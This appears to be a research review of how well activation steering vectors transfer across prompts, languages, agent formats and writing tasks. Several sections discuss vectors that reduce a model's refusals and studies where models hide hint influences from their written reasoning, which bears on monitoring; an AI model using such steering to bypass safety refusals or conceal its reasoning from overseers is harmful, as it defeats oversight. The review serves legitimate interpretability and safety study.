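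To investigate why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from many overlapping directions, one of which was the true direction of the trait. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction. On this account, a low ratio is a sign that the vector matches the true direction poorly. But the simulation assumes that a single true direction exists, so it can't show whether real traits have one.

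Another measure compares a concept's representation at a given layer with the directions that affect the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between this measure and the largest steering effect across five models. For some factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B, the middle layer contained the information but not in a form aligned with the output, and steering there had no effect.

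These measures take little compute and can be calculated before a vector is used. They predict a vector's effect under the kind of prompt that produced the activations, but none of these studies used them to predict how much of that effect is lost under a different kind. They should still help indirectly, because vectors that are weak under the original kind of prompt are usually weak under others.

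### Newer models and free text

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested the same kind of vector on seven behaviours in Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested the vectors on another set without changing either. The vectors raised or lowered the probability of the trait answer by an average of 0.124 on the new questions, almost the same as the 0.125 on the first set. Because these are averages over questions, the probability may still have moved the wrong way on many individual questions.

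Raj also compared each vector with 20 others built from the same data after randomly swapping the trait and non-trait answers within pairs. This keeps the questions and the procedure but removes the information about the trait. The swapped vectors had an average effect of about 0.001, so the real vectors' effect depends on that information. In 27.5% of cases, though, at least one swapped vector did as well as the real one, and for Llama 3.1 this happened in almost half of cases.

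Multiple-choice tests are convenient, but users normally want text. Tan and colleagues relied on earlier findings that a model's multiple-choice answers generally match the text it writes. Raj checked this by having the four models answer 24 open questions for each of three behaviours, with the vector pushing towards the behaviour, with it pushing against the behaviour, and with no vector. A language model rated the behaviour in each answer from 0 to 4, without being told which condition had produced the answer.

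| Behaviour | Pushed against | Unsteered | Pushed towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusing requests | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Making things up | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. The refusal vector could reduce refusals but not increase them. The vector for made-up content raised that score in both directions, perhaps because any large disturbance makes a model less accurate. Raj removed 12 of the 288 sets of three answers, all from Llama 3.1, before rating because at least one answer in each never ended. No human checked the ratings, but the judge's errors could produce this pattern only if they differed between steered and unsteered text.

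*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts hardly responded to steering at standard strengths. Raising the strength to 8 almost always changed the scores, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic. Even moderate steering can reduce accuracy. Raj limited the strength with the aim that accuracy on three general benchmarks would fall by no more than 3 percentage points, but accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems that the limit didn't cover fell by 10.2 points on average. The set had only 64 problems, so most of the individual drops were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

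Other steering methods have had similar trouble. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by comparing the predictions of a model's last layer with those of an earlier one. On a truthfulness test, it raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%, but left that of Llama 2 at the same size unchanged at 29%.

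## Steering vectors moved between datasets, languages and agent tasks

Tan and colleagues changed only the instructions around a question. Four studies from 2026 moved steering vectors further: one between languages, one between sets of exam questions, and two from a chat to an agent that uses tools. A weak result after such a move could come from the vector's source or from the setting where it is applied. To find out which, researchers can test every vector in every setting, as in the earlier table of film and product reviews.

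### From one language to another

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, tested whether a vector built from metaphors in one language makes a model write metaphors in another. They studied four figures of speech (metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm) in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. For each language and figure, they built the usual average-difference vector from up to 500 human-labelled examples of the figure and the same number of plain image captions, then scaled it to a standard length. They had no suitable sarcasm data for Spanish or German, which left 22 vectors for each of four models: Qwen3 with 8 and with 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3.

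In the test, the model received a new caption and a request to continue the sentence, both in the target language. The request didn't mention any figure of speech. Another language model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, labelled whether the continuation contained the intended figure, and its labels matched a human reader's on 93.5% of 800 English and Chinese texts. When Llama was steered with the Spanish idiom vector and given an English caption about a boy who had just hit a baseball, it wrote that he "grinned from ear to ear".

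A small side experiment with metaphors gives a grid that is easy to read. For this one, Liu and colleagues built the vectors from 50 pairs of sentences per language that had the same meaning, one metaphorical ("His words were daggers to her heart") and one literal. They steered Qwen3-8B and counted the continuations with a metaphor out of 100:

| Vector built on | Tested on English | Tested on Chinese |
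|---|---|---|
| English | 76% | 83% |
| Chinese | 83% | 86% |
| No vector | 30% | 49% |

Each column compares vectors from different source languages on the same target language. On English text, the Chinese vector beat the native English one by 7 points, so the target drop is −7. Each row shows one vector applied to different target languages. The English vector scored 83% in Chinese and 76% in English, but the unsteered model already used more metaphors in Chinese. Subtracting the "no vector" row gives gains of 46 points in English and 34 in Chinese for the English vector, and 53 and 37 for the Chinese vector. These gains differ by 12 and 16 points between target languages but by only 7 and 3 between source languages, so the target language appears to matter more than the source.

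However, that conclusion depends on the scale. The Chinese rate could rise by at most 51 points and the English rate by at most 70. The English vector achieved 66% of the possible gain in English and 67% in Chinese, while the Chinese vector achieved 76% in English and 73% in Chinese. Measured this way, the target language hardly matters. With 100 texts per cell, differences this small could be due to chance, but the gains over the unsteered model are too large for that.

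The main experiment was much larger, covering 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure of speech. On average, steering with a vector from another language raised the share of texts with the intended figure from 12.1% to 20.4%. The gain was statistically significant in 233 combinations, and 6 showed a significant loss. The average gain was 17.2 percentage points for metaphors, 5.6 for idioms, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm. In tests within each language, random vectors of the same strength mostly left the share close to its unsteered level, so the gains depend on the vector's direction.

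For each language, Liu and colleagues averaged the gains from its vectors in the other languages, and the gains that the other languages' vectors produced in it. These are the results for Qwen3-8B over idiom, metaphor and irony, in percentage points:

| Language | Average gain as source | Average gain as target |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2 | 20.4 |
| Chinese | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| Bengali | 22.6 | −0.7 |
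| Spanish | 9.5 | 14.0 |
| Italian | 16.5 | 11.8 |
| German | 6.7 | 19.4 |

The gain from steering depended on both the source language and the target language. Bengali was the best source and the worst target, while German was the weakest source and one of the best targets. The averages slightly exaggerate this contrast because no language serves as its own target. Bengali's source average leaves out the Bengali texts, which responded least to steering, while every other language's source average includes them. If each gain is the sum of a source effect and a target effect, correcting for this reduces Bengali's lead over German as a source from 15.9 points to 12.4.

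The gains on Bengali texts were probably weak because Qwen3-8B has trouble writing figures of speech in Bengali. When Liu and colleagues asked it directly for each figure of speech, it succeeded 20.8% of the time in Bengali, compared with an average of 51.2% across the six languages. Ministral succeeded 61.1% of the time in Bengali, and the imported vectors raised the Bengali rate on that model by 6 points.

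Steering vectors from other languages sometimes work better than native ones. On German text, Qwen3-8B produced the intended figure of speech 27.2% of the time with vectors from other languages and 20.2% with the German vector. On Italian text, the native vector did better, at 23.2% against 16.4%. To see what the vectors have in common, the researchers steered with the average of the vectors from the other five languages (or fewer, for sarcasm). They also steered with what remained of the native vector after removing its component along this average. The average did at least as well as the native vector in 15 of 24 pairs of model and language, and the remainder did worse than the native vector in all 24.

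The results for metaphors in Qwen3-8B suggest why. In English, the native vector raised the rate by 29.6 points and the average of the other languages' vectors raised it by 53.8, while the remainder of the English vector lowered it by 7.6. That remainder may reflect some peculiarity of the English collection. Averaging over languages weakens such peculiarities, since most of the other languages' metaphors came from different collections. But the part of a vector specific to one language can also be useful. In Italian, the remainder alone raised the rate by 48.0 points, more than the 27.8 from the average of the other languages.

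The languages may also share something broader than one figure of speech. Liu and colleagues steered English and Chinese texts with vectors for the wrong figures, averaged over the other languages. These raised the rate of the intended figure from 16.1% to 22.8%, nearly three quarters of the gain from vectors for the right figure, which raised it to 25.3%. The vectors for all four figures probably contain a general difference between expressive writing and image captions.

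### From one kind of question to another

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this reasoning for signs of trouble. That works only if the model mentions what influenced its answer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to make models mention these influences more often. They inserted a hint pointing to a wrong answer into multiple-choice questions from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBH (hard reasoning puzzles). The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a metadata tag containing the answer, a piece of grading code that accepts one letter, or an answer obtained through unauthorised access.

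They built each vector by contrasting reasoning that mentioned the hint with reasoning that didn't. A language model, GPT-5 nano, judged whether a text mentioned it. The acknowledgement score is the change in the share of answers that mention the hint:

$$\Delta_{ack} = \frac{n_{conv} - n_{regr}}{n}$$

$n_{conv}$ is the number of answers that mention the hint only with steering, $n_{regr}$ is the number that mention it only without steering, and $n$ is the number of questions. Both counts are needed because any disturbance changes some answers. For the professor's hint in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the vector added mentions to 29% of MMLU answers and removed them from 3%, a gain of 26 points. On GPQA it added mentions to 22% and removed them from 16%, a gain of 6 points.

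Nguyen and colleagues filled in two kinds of grid for each model. One crossed the four hint types on GPQA, and the other crossed the three datasets with the professor's hint. The diagonal of a grid holds the native scores, from vectors tested in the setting that produced them. For the hint types, the diagonals were as follows, in percentage points:

| Hint on GPQA | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
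| Professor's opinion | +6 | +5 |
| Metadata tag | +4 | −2 |
| Grading code | +1 | +6 |
| Leaked answer | +18 | −4 |

In the grids for Gemma 3 12B, the cells in each column were close to that column's diagonal value whichever vector was used, as expected if the target determines the result. If the source determined it, the cells along each row would be similar. Vectors built on other hints also worked best on the leaked answer, and vectors from other datasets had their largest effect on MMLU.

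The team compared each off-diagonal cell with the native scores for the setting where the vector was tested and the setting where it was built. Across all three models, which also included a 4-billion-parameter Gemma, the correlation with the test setting's score was 0.87 for hint types and 0.97 for datasets, while the correlation with the source setting's score was 0.11 and 0.22. Calderon and colleagues had found something similar for ordinary language tasks, where an imported model's score followed the native model's score in the same domain.

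Nguyen and colleagues point out that the high correlations are partly an artefact. Each cell shares its questions and unsteered answers with the native score in its column, so chance fluctuations move both together. When the team calculated the two from separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 for hint types and 0.75 for datasets. They attribute the remaining gap to the small samples. Their correction for that noise gives a result compatible with a perfect correlation, but it is imprecise for hint types. The low correlations with the source also need caution, because off the diagonal a vector from a responsive setting is usually tested in a less responsive one, which pushes the correlation down.

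The evidence from Qwen is weaker. Vectors from all three datasets raised mentions on GPQA, although those from MMLU and BBH had no effect on their own datasets. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a vector can capture a useful feature even if it does nothing in its source setting. But with the native vector, about 20 of 136 answers began to mention the hint and about 14 stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. All three vectors were also compared with the same unsteered answers, so if those contained unusually few mentions, all three effects would look positive.

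The study also lacks a comparison with random vectors. Vectors found by gradient descent were almost at right angles to those made from averages, yet all four ways of building a vector gave gains of 24 to 28 points on MMLU. Several directions could each encourage a model to mention the hint. Or almost any vector added at those layers might have this effect on Gemma 3 12B, which would explain why the source hardly matters.

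The vector made the model mention the hint more often without making it rely on the hint more. On GPQA, Gemma 3 12B chose the hinted answer 71% of the time without steering and 70% with it, while the share of those answers that didn't mention the hint fell from 48% to 42%. On MMLU with the professor's hint, that share fell from 31% to 5%.

### From a chat to an agent

*Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) took steering vectors calibrated on single chat replies and applied them in ReAct, a common agent format in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result. The vectors changed how often a model refuses requests, and Pinto presented each request both as plain chat and as an agent task. For a vector that reduces refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, the effect in the agent was 1.45 times the effect in chat. Across models, this ratio ranged from 0.43 for Yi-1.5-9B to 2.00 for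 Gemma-2-9B.

The vector still reached the model's last layers at 83% to 116% of its chat level, so the agent format did not erase it, but the strength of the model's behavioural response changed. Pinto traced this change to the ReAct format itself, because the change appeared before the agent had read any tool results.

These ratios came from one steering strength per model, and Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found that such a ratio can mislead. This second study varied the strength over a wide range in both settings, with 200 requests per test. Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and read off the strength that produced half of the full effect:

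| Model | Intended effect | Half effect in chat | Half effect in agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | More refusals | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 3 12B | More refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | More refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fewer refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Fewer refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | More refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |

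Strengths have different units in different models, so only the last column can be compared across rows. Most agents needed less strength than the chat version of the same model, but the Llama agent needed about a fifth more. For Qwen2.5 3B, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The Llama result is also uncertain, because its margin of error includes zero when Pinto excludes the strengths at which the measurements become unreliable.

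The ratio of the agent's effect to the chat model's at a single strength depends on where that strength falls on the two curves. For the vector that increases refusals in Qwen2.5 7B, the agent already shows half of the full effect at a strength of about 20 and the chat model shows much less, so the ratio is large. At 53, both curves have nearly levelled off and the ratio is 1.04. Over the whole range of strengths, it varied between 0.84 and 10.05. In all five cases where Pinto could check, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others.

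Retuning the steering strength appeared to restore the effect, since the curves for chat and for the agent levelled off within about 1 percentage point of each other. This is weak evidence for vectors that reduce refusals, because both curves end near zero refusals regardless of how many there were to remove. In OLMo 2, the curves levelled off at exactly the same height, but the achievable reduction still differed by about 18 points. The second study did not include Yi-1.5-9B, which had lost more than half of its chat effect in the first, so it is unknown whether stronger steering would have restored it.

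Pinto also tested whether a shift in strength describes the data better than a uniformly larger or smaller effect. With the full range of strengths, a shift fitted better in all five cases. Without the unreliable high strengths, it was clearly better in three cases, tied in one and slightly worse in one, within the margin of error.

The chat prompt contained an instruction to comply that the agent prompt lacked, so the comparison isn't purely one of chat against agent. The vectors also came from chat and might suit it better, so on one model Pinto built another vector from requests in the agent format. The agent still reached a given effect at a lower strength than the chat model did in all 20 comparisons that met the study's quality criteria.

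### Wrong direction or wrong strength

A vector that fails in a new setting may have the wrong direction, so that it no longer carries the attribute there, or it may have the right direction and the wrong strength. One test at the old strength can't distinguish these. The following sum can, if a native vector is available. Let $E_{imp}(\alpha)$ and $E_{nat}(\alpha)$ be the effects of the imported and the native vector in the target setting at strength $\alpha$, and let $\alpha_0$ be the strength chosen in the source setting. Then

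$$\max_\alpha E_{nat} - E_{imp}(\alpha_0) = \Big[\max_\alpha E_{imp} - E_{imp}(\alpha_0)\Big] + \Big[\max_\alpha E_{nat} - \max_\alpha E_{imp}\Big]$$

where each maximum covers only strengths at which the text stays coherent. The first bracket is the loss from a wrong strength, which retuning recovers. The second is the loss from a wrong direction, which remains at every strength.

Suppose the railway company builds a cheerfulness vector from chat replies and uses it in an agent that books tickets. At strength 4, which was used for chat, the vector raises the share of cheerful messages by 20 points. At strength 7 it raises the share by 45 points, and a vector built from agent messages raises it by at most 50. Of the 30-point gap between the chat vector at its old strength and the agent vector at its best, 25 points are due to the strength and 5 to the direction.

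If even the native vector has almost no effect at any strength, the sum can't show whether the imported one is at fault. This happened with the professor's hint on GPQA, where Gemma 3 12B's native gains were 4, 6 and 4 points at strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. On MMLU they were 28, 26 and 28. Tripling the strength changed little on either dataset, so a badly chosen strength in this range doesn't explain the difference between them. However, the team chose a separate layer for each dataset, which could explain part of it.

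Sarcasm failed in a similar way. With Qwen3-8B and English prompts, Liu and colleagues tried the native vectors at four strengths:

| Strength | Metaphor | Incoherent metaphor texts | Sarcasm | Incoherent sarcasm texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 65% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 11% | 0% | 72% |
| 2.0 | 46% | 70% | 0% | 83% |

Without steering, the rates were 35% for metaphor and 0% for sarcasm. The sarcasm vector ruined the text before it produced any sarcasm, which suggests that the direction or the layer was wrong. Instructing the model to be sarcastic would help show whether it could write sarcasm after these captions.

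The useful range of strengths can be narrow. In the metaphor columns, half of the best strength had almost no effect, and double that strength made most of the text incoherent. The 408 comparisons between languages all used a strength of 1.0, so some of the weak results in that grid may be due to the wrong strength. The team scaled the strength to the typical size of the activations in the target language, which removes one possible cause. Pinto's results suggest that such scaling isn't always enough. In all five cases measured, activations were 9% to 14% smaller in the agent than in chat, so every agent should have needed less strength, but the Llama agent needed more.

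Steering too strongly can also look like steering in the wrong direction. When Pinto steered the OLMo 2 agent towards refusal at strength 30, it refused almost every request. At 43 the measured effect was zero, because only 2 of 200 outputs were still coherent. Someone who tested only at 43 would conclude that the vector had stopped working in the agent. The collapse also distorted the fitted curve, which put the half effect at strength 37, so Pinto excluded this case from the results.

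The cosine similarity of two steering vectors is poor evidence of whether they will steer a model. In Gemma 3 12B, the professor-hint vectors from BBH and MMLU had a similarity of only 0.04, but the BBH vector still made the model mention the hint more often on MMLU. In Qwen 3.5, vectors from different datasets had similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 but little effect.

Pinto tried to avoid testing a range of strengths by predicting the shift from measurements taken before the model writes anything. The method fitted the first models closely, but it predicted that the Gemma 3 12B agent would need more strength than the chat model, and the agent needed 38% less. For now, finding the right strength requires trying several in the target setting.

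## Writing-style vectors applied to summaries and emails

Subbiah and colleagues built 36 vectors for writing styles, such as formal tone, rhetorical questions and rhyme. They tuned each vector on short general questions, then used the vectors to write summaries and emails. This experiment is the closest to the railway company's problem, because a style taken from one kind of writing has to appear in another.

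The summary and email tasks came from PLUME, a benchmark for adapting text to a user's preferences. The model must summarise a document or write an email based on it. The summaries cover news articles, forum posts, encyclopedia entries, film reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. The emails are based on requests for personal advice, reviews of papers, summaries of papers, and tweets about papers. Using 25 documents from each of these nine collections gave 125 summaries and 100 emails to write. PLUME gives each collection its own set of styles. The set for forum posts, for example, includes headers, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis and the style of a tweet.

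### Building and tuning the vectors

For each style, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote general questions, instructions to use the style, and instructions to avoid it. The two models to be steered, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered the questions under both kinds of instruction. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the style. The team kept answers scoring above 50 from the first group and below 50 from the second, then computed the usual difference between the two groups' averages over all tokens. Both groups cover the same subjects, so the subject should cancel out. But if answers with headers tend to be long, the vector for headers will also make text longer.

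Subbiah and colleagues chose a layer and a strength by trying strengths from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20 on five random questions. They kept the setting that expressed the style most strongly with an average coherence score of at least 75, then tested strengths up to 0.5 above and below it in steps of 0.1. Earlier studies generally accepted a coherence of 50, but they used a higher threshold to exclude repetitive or confused text. This limits how strong the steering can be, so a style can score badly either because its vector captures little of the style or because the text becomes incoherent before the style appears.

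Five questions are very few for choosing among about 20 settings. The setting with the best score will often be one that happened to suit those five, so its score is likely to drop on any new text, even another short answer. Subbiah and colleagues describe the scores before transfer as a best case. Some of the drop on summaries and emails may therefore come from how the setting was chosen rather than from the change in the type of text.

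### Which styles worked on short answers

Six styles ranked among the ten most effective in both Qwen and Llama: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six ranked among the ten least effective in both: tweet style, third-person narration, question-and-answer format, rhyme, conditional sentences and screenplay format. Emojis worked very well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama. When a style vector failed, Qwen more often wrote incoherent text and Llama more often wrote text without the style.

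Subbiah and colleagues conclude that a vector works best for styles that language models already use often and that affect the whole text. This fits the method, which adds the same vector at every token and so can't easily produce something that has to appear in a particular place, such as rhyme, which matters mostly at the ends of lines. Capitals and rhetorical questions also affect only parts of a text, but they can appear almost anywhere. Third-person narration is harder to explain, since it affects every sentence and still ranked near the bottom. Perhaps the reason is that a question about making good coffee doesn't involve a person to narrate about.

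### What changed in summaries and emails

Many styles scored very differently on the new tasks. In both models, second-person narration and headers transferred poorly, while tweet style became much stronger. More styles lost much of their effect in summaries than in emails. Subbiah and colleagues suggest this may be because summarising is more impersonal.

The three styles they single out don't support this explanation well. Second-person narration transferred poorly even though PLUME assigns it to emails, the more personal of the two tasks. Headers are very impersonal, but they did badly in summaries. Tweet style is informal, and it became stronger in summaries, even though PLUME assigns it to the same forum posts as headers.

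PLUME assigns different styles to summaries and emails, so the team never tested the same style in both tasks. The greater loss in summaries could therefore come from the styles rather than the task. Testing all 36 styles in both tasks would separate the two effects.

Another explanation is that some styles better suit a text's length and layout. A summary of a forum post is already short, like a tweet, and has little to divide under headers. Chat models often use headers and address the reader as "you" when answering general questions, even without steering. The high scores for headers and second-person narration on short questions may partly reflect this default behavior.

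Scores for unsteered text in each setting would show how much the vector adds. Suppose that unsteered answers score 40 for headers and steered answers score 80, while unsteered summaries score 5 and steered summaries score 45. The steered score is 35 points lower for summaries than for answers, but the vector adds 40 points in both settings.

### Separating the judge from the task

A different judge, GPT-4o, scored the summaries and emails on a scale from −2 to 2. The two judges' scores may not be comparable even after conversion to a common scale. If GPT-4o gives 0 to an email that neither follows nor contradicts the requested style, a simple conversion puts that email at 50 out of 100, but GPT-4.1-mini might score the same email close to 0. The change of judge could therefore raise or lower the scores.

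Let $S_A$ be the score from the judge of the short answers and $S_B$ the score from the judge of the emails, on the same scale. The measured gap is then

$$S_A^{\text{short}} - S_B^{\text{email}} = \big[S_A^{\text{short}} - S_A^{\text{email}}\big] + \big[S_A^{\text{email}} - S_B^{\text{email}}\big]$$

The first bracket is the change in score between tasks under one judge, and the second is the disagreement between the judges about the same emails. For example, a style might score 80 on short answers with the first judge and 50 on emails with the second. If the first judge would have given those emails 70, only 10 of the 30 points lost come from the change of task. Subbiah and colleagues didn't measure $S_A^{\text{email}}$, the first judge's score on emails, so the size of the loss from the change of task is uncertain.

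Having both judges score all the texts would show how much of the gap is due to the change of judge, though each task would still need its own human-labelled sample. The differences between styles are better evidence than the average loss, because a stricter judge alone can't explain why results worsened for headers but improved for tweet style.

Even with a perfect judge, the study couldn't show whether a vector failed because of its direction or its strength, because it has no vectors built from summaries or emails and the team didn't retune the original ones for the new tasks. It also doesn't report what the models do when the prompt simply asks for the style, which would show whether they can write a summary with headers at all.

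### Several styles at once

PLUME's users want several styles in the same text. Subbiah and colleagues therefore combined pairs of vectors on the short questions, with the original judge, so the losses here can't come from a new task or a new judge. They tried four methods:

- adding each vector at its own best layer
- removing from one vector the part that points along the other, then adding both
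- averaging the two vectors at their tuned strengths
- scaling both vectors to length 1 before averaging them

A single vector had an average style score of about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama. With two vectors, the average scores were:

| Method | Qwen: style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Overlap removed | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
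| Tuned average | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Length 1, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Length 1, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of style, and only the vectors scaled to length 1 kept coherence above 75. Style scores in summaries and emails fell further with each added vector. With four vectors, most methods scored zero or below on the scale from −2 to 2.

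Part of this loss comes from weaker steering of each style. The method that scales vectors to length 1 adds

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{v_j}{\|v_j\|}$$

so if the $n$ vectors are at right angles, each style gets a push of only $\alpha/n$. The team fixed $\alpha$ at twice the average length of a steering vector. With two styles, each gets about as much as its own vector would give at strength 1, the lowest setting in the first search. With four styles, each gets half of that. This would also explain why coherence rose as the team added vectors. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that $\alpha$ should increase with the number of styles, which means tuning it again for every combination.

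*ORBIT* (2026) reports that a vector's length varies with the trait and the layer, so when vectors are added together, the longest ones can dominate. Length can't fully explain this, however, because Subbiah and colleagues often saw one style dominate even after scaling both vectors to the same length.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that simply adding the vectors together works reliably if each has the right layer and strength. It combined vectors for output language, conciseness and complying with requests that a model would normally refuse. Those three attributes probably interfere with each other less than four styles that all affect the same sentences.

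### Summaries of dialogues, news and scientific papers

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering vectors on summaries of short messenger-style dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. They steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of the summaries in thirteen Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

Each vector came from about 100 pairs of texts, except for topics, which used 49 pairs of topic descriptions. Each sentiment pair was a positive and a negative sentence on the same subject. Each readability pair was a simple and a sophisticated summary of the same invented article. The sentiment vector therefore had to transfer from sentences to summaries, whereas the readability vector was derived from summaries.

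Braun and colleagues controlled topic, sentiment and readability in dialogues, news and papers at every model size. This is more encouraging than the result from Subbiah and colleagues, but the attributes are broader and a model can express them in almost any sentence. The study doesn't measure how much control was lost between domains, because it has no vectors built separately for each one.

Toxicity was the exception. Steering rarely made a summary toxic below a strength of about 2, and above that, the text often became repeated insults. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid toxic text. Steering away from toxicity had no measurable effect, because the unsteered summaries were hardly toxic.

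### When text starts to repeat and invent

Braun and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to rate 250 summaries at each strength, on scales from 0 to 1. Positive strengths steered towards simple language and negative ones towards complex language:

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
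| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Simplicity peaked at a strength of 0.5, where the text was as fluent as without steering. Stronger steering damaged the summary without making it simpler. In the other direction, a strength of −1 achieved most of the effect with little loss of quality. Quality fell sharply between 1 and 1.5 in both directions. These strengths can't be compared with those of Subbiah and colleagues because the vectors and layers differ.

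The limit also depends on the attribute and the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the summaries' similarity to human-written ones stayed steady under sentiment steering up to a strength of 1.5 in either direction, but fell substantially under toxicity steering above 1. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

A steered summary can also be fluent but wrong. In one news article, the airline Finnair faced criticism on social media and had to retract a claim that it didn't fly over Ukraine. Steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, Llama 3.2 1B wrote that people had praised Finnair for reassuring its passengers. Tuning a vector on answers to general questions can't reveal this kind of error, because those answers have no source to contradict, and a coherence score of 75 wouldn't reveal it either.

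To measure the problem, Braun and colleagues checked 25 news summaries per setting by hand and counted contradictions of the source:

| Model and attribute | Strength −1.5 | Unsteered | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |

With readability steering in Llama 3.1 8B, the count rose from 1 to 2 at a strength of −1.5. Steered summaries contained more contradictions than unsteered ones in all these settings, though most of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance. Sentiment steering caused more errors than readability steering, as expected, since a positive summary of bad news has to leave something out or make something up. The railway company's timetable email carries the same risk, because an email steered toward cheerfulness might announce an extra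 train that doesn't exist.

Braun and colleagues also tried steering only when needed. Before generating each token, they checked whether the model's activation already lay further towards the attribute than the average positive example, and if so they did not add the steering vector. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage to the text but usually weakened the control.

### Steering compared with prompting

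For each attribute, Braun and colleagues also added a short phrase to the request, such as one asking for "simple and easy to understand language". They compared the two methods on news summaries from Llama 3.2 1B. The sentiment scores run from −1 to 1, and the reading level is an estimated US school grade.

| | Sentiment, towards negative / positive | Reading level, towards complex / simple |
|---|---|---|
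| No control | −0.08 | 12.6 |
| Prompting | −0.30 / 0.27 | 15.2 / 10.4 |
| Steering, strength 1 | −0.30 / 0.20 | 13.7 / 10.2 |
| Steering, strength 2 | −0.55 / 0.79 | 14.3 / 11.1 |

At strength 1, steering did about as well as prompting on sentiment and simple language, but worse on complex language. Steering did better than prompting on sentiment at strength 2, but by then the quality of summaries had already suffered. Prompting hardly affected quality. It also improved more than steering with model size, so the two methods were level in larger models.

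Combining prompting with steering worked best. In Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as much as steering alone did at 1.5, so the combination can achieve the same effect at a less damaging strength. At strengths above 1, however, the combination harmed the text more than steering alone did.

The choice of attribute matters more than this comparison suggests. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested language features, sentiment and personality at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broad level requires only enthusiasm, the middle level requires celebratory emphasis, and the exact level requires the word "hooray". A language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 on the attribute, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.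 The table gives averages over the three areas for Qwen2.5-7B and then Llama-3.1-8B, which Subbiah and colleagues also used.

| Method | Broad | Middle | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 2.75 / 2.85 | 2.84 / 3.12 | 3.11 / 2.72 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.08 / 3.33 | 3.36 / 3.50 | 3.27 / 3.21 |
| Average-difference vector | 2.69 / 2.68 | 2.70 / 2.83 | 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Trained vector | 2.79 / 2.87 | 2.74 / 2.78 | 1.01 / 1.00 |

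For broad attributes, the vectors worked almost as well as a plain instruction. For exact requirements, the average-difference vector almost never worked, and the trained vector scored only about a third as high as an instruction. Each vector was tested on the same kind of question it was built from, so a change of domain can't explain these low scores. Much of the weakness of some styles in Subbiah and colleagues' experiment may likewise come from the styles themselves. A company could reasonably use a vector to give its emails a warm tone, but it should put a required closing phrase in the prompt.

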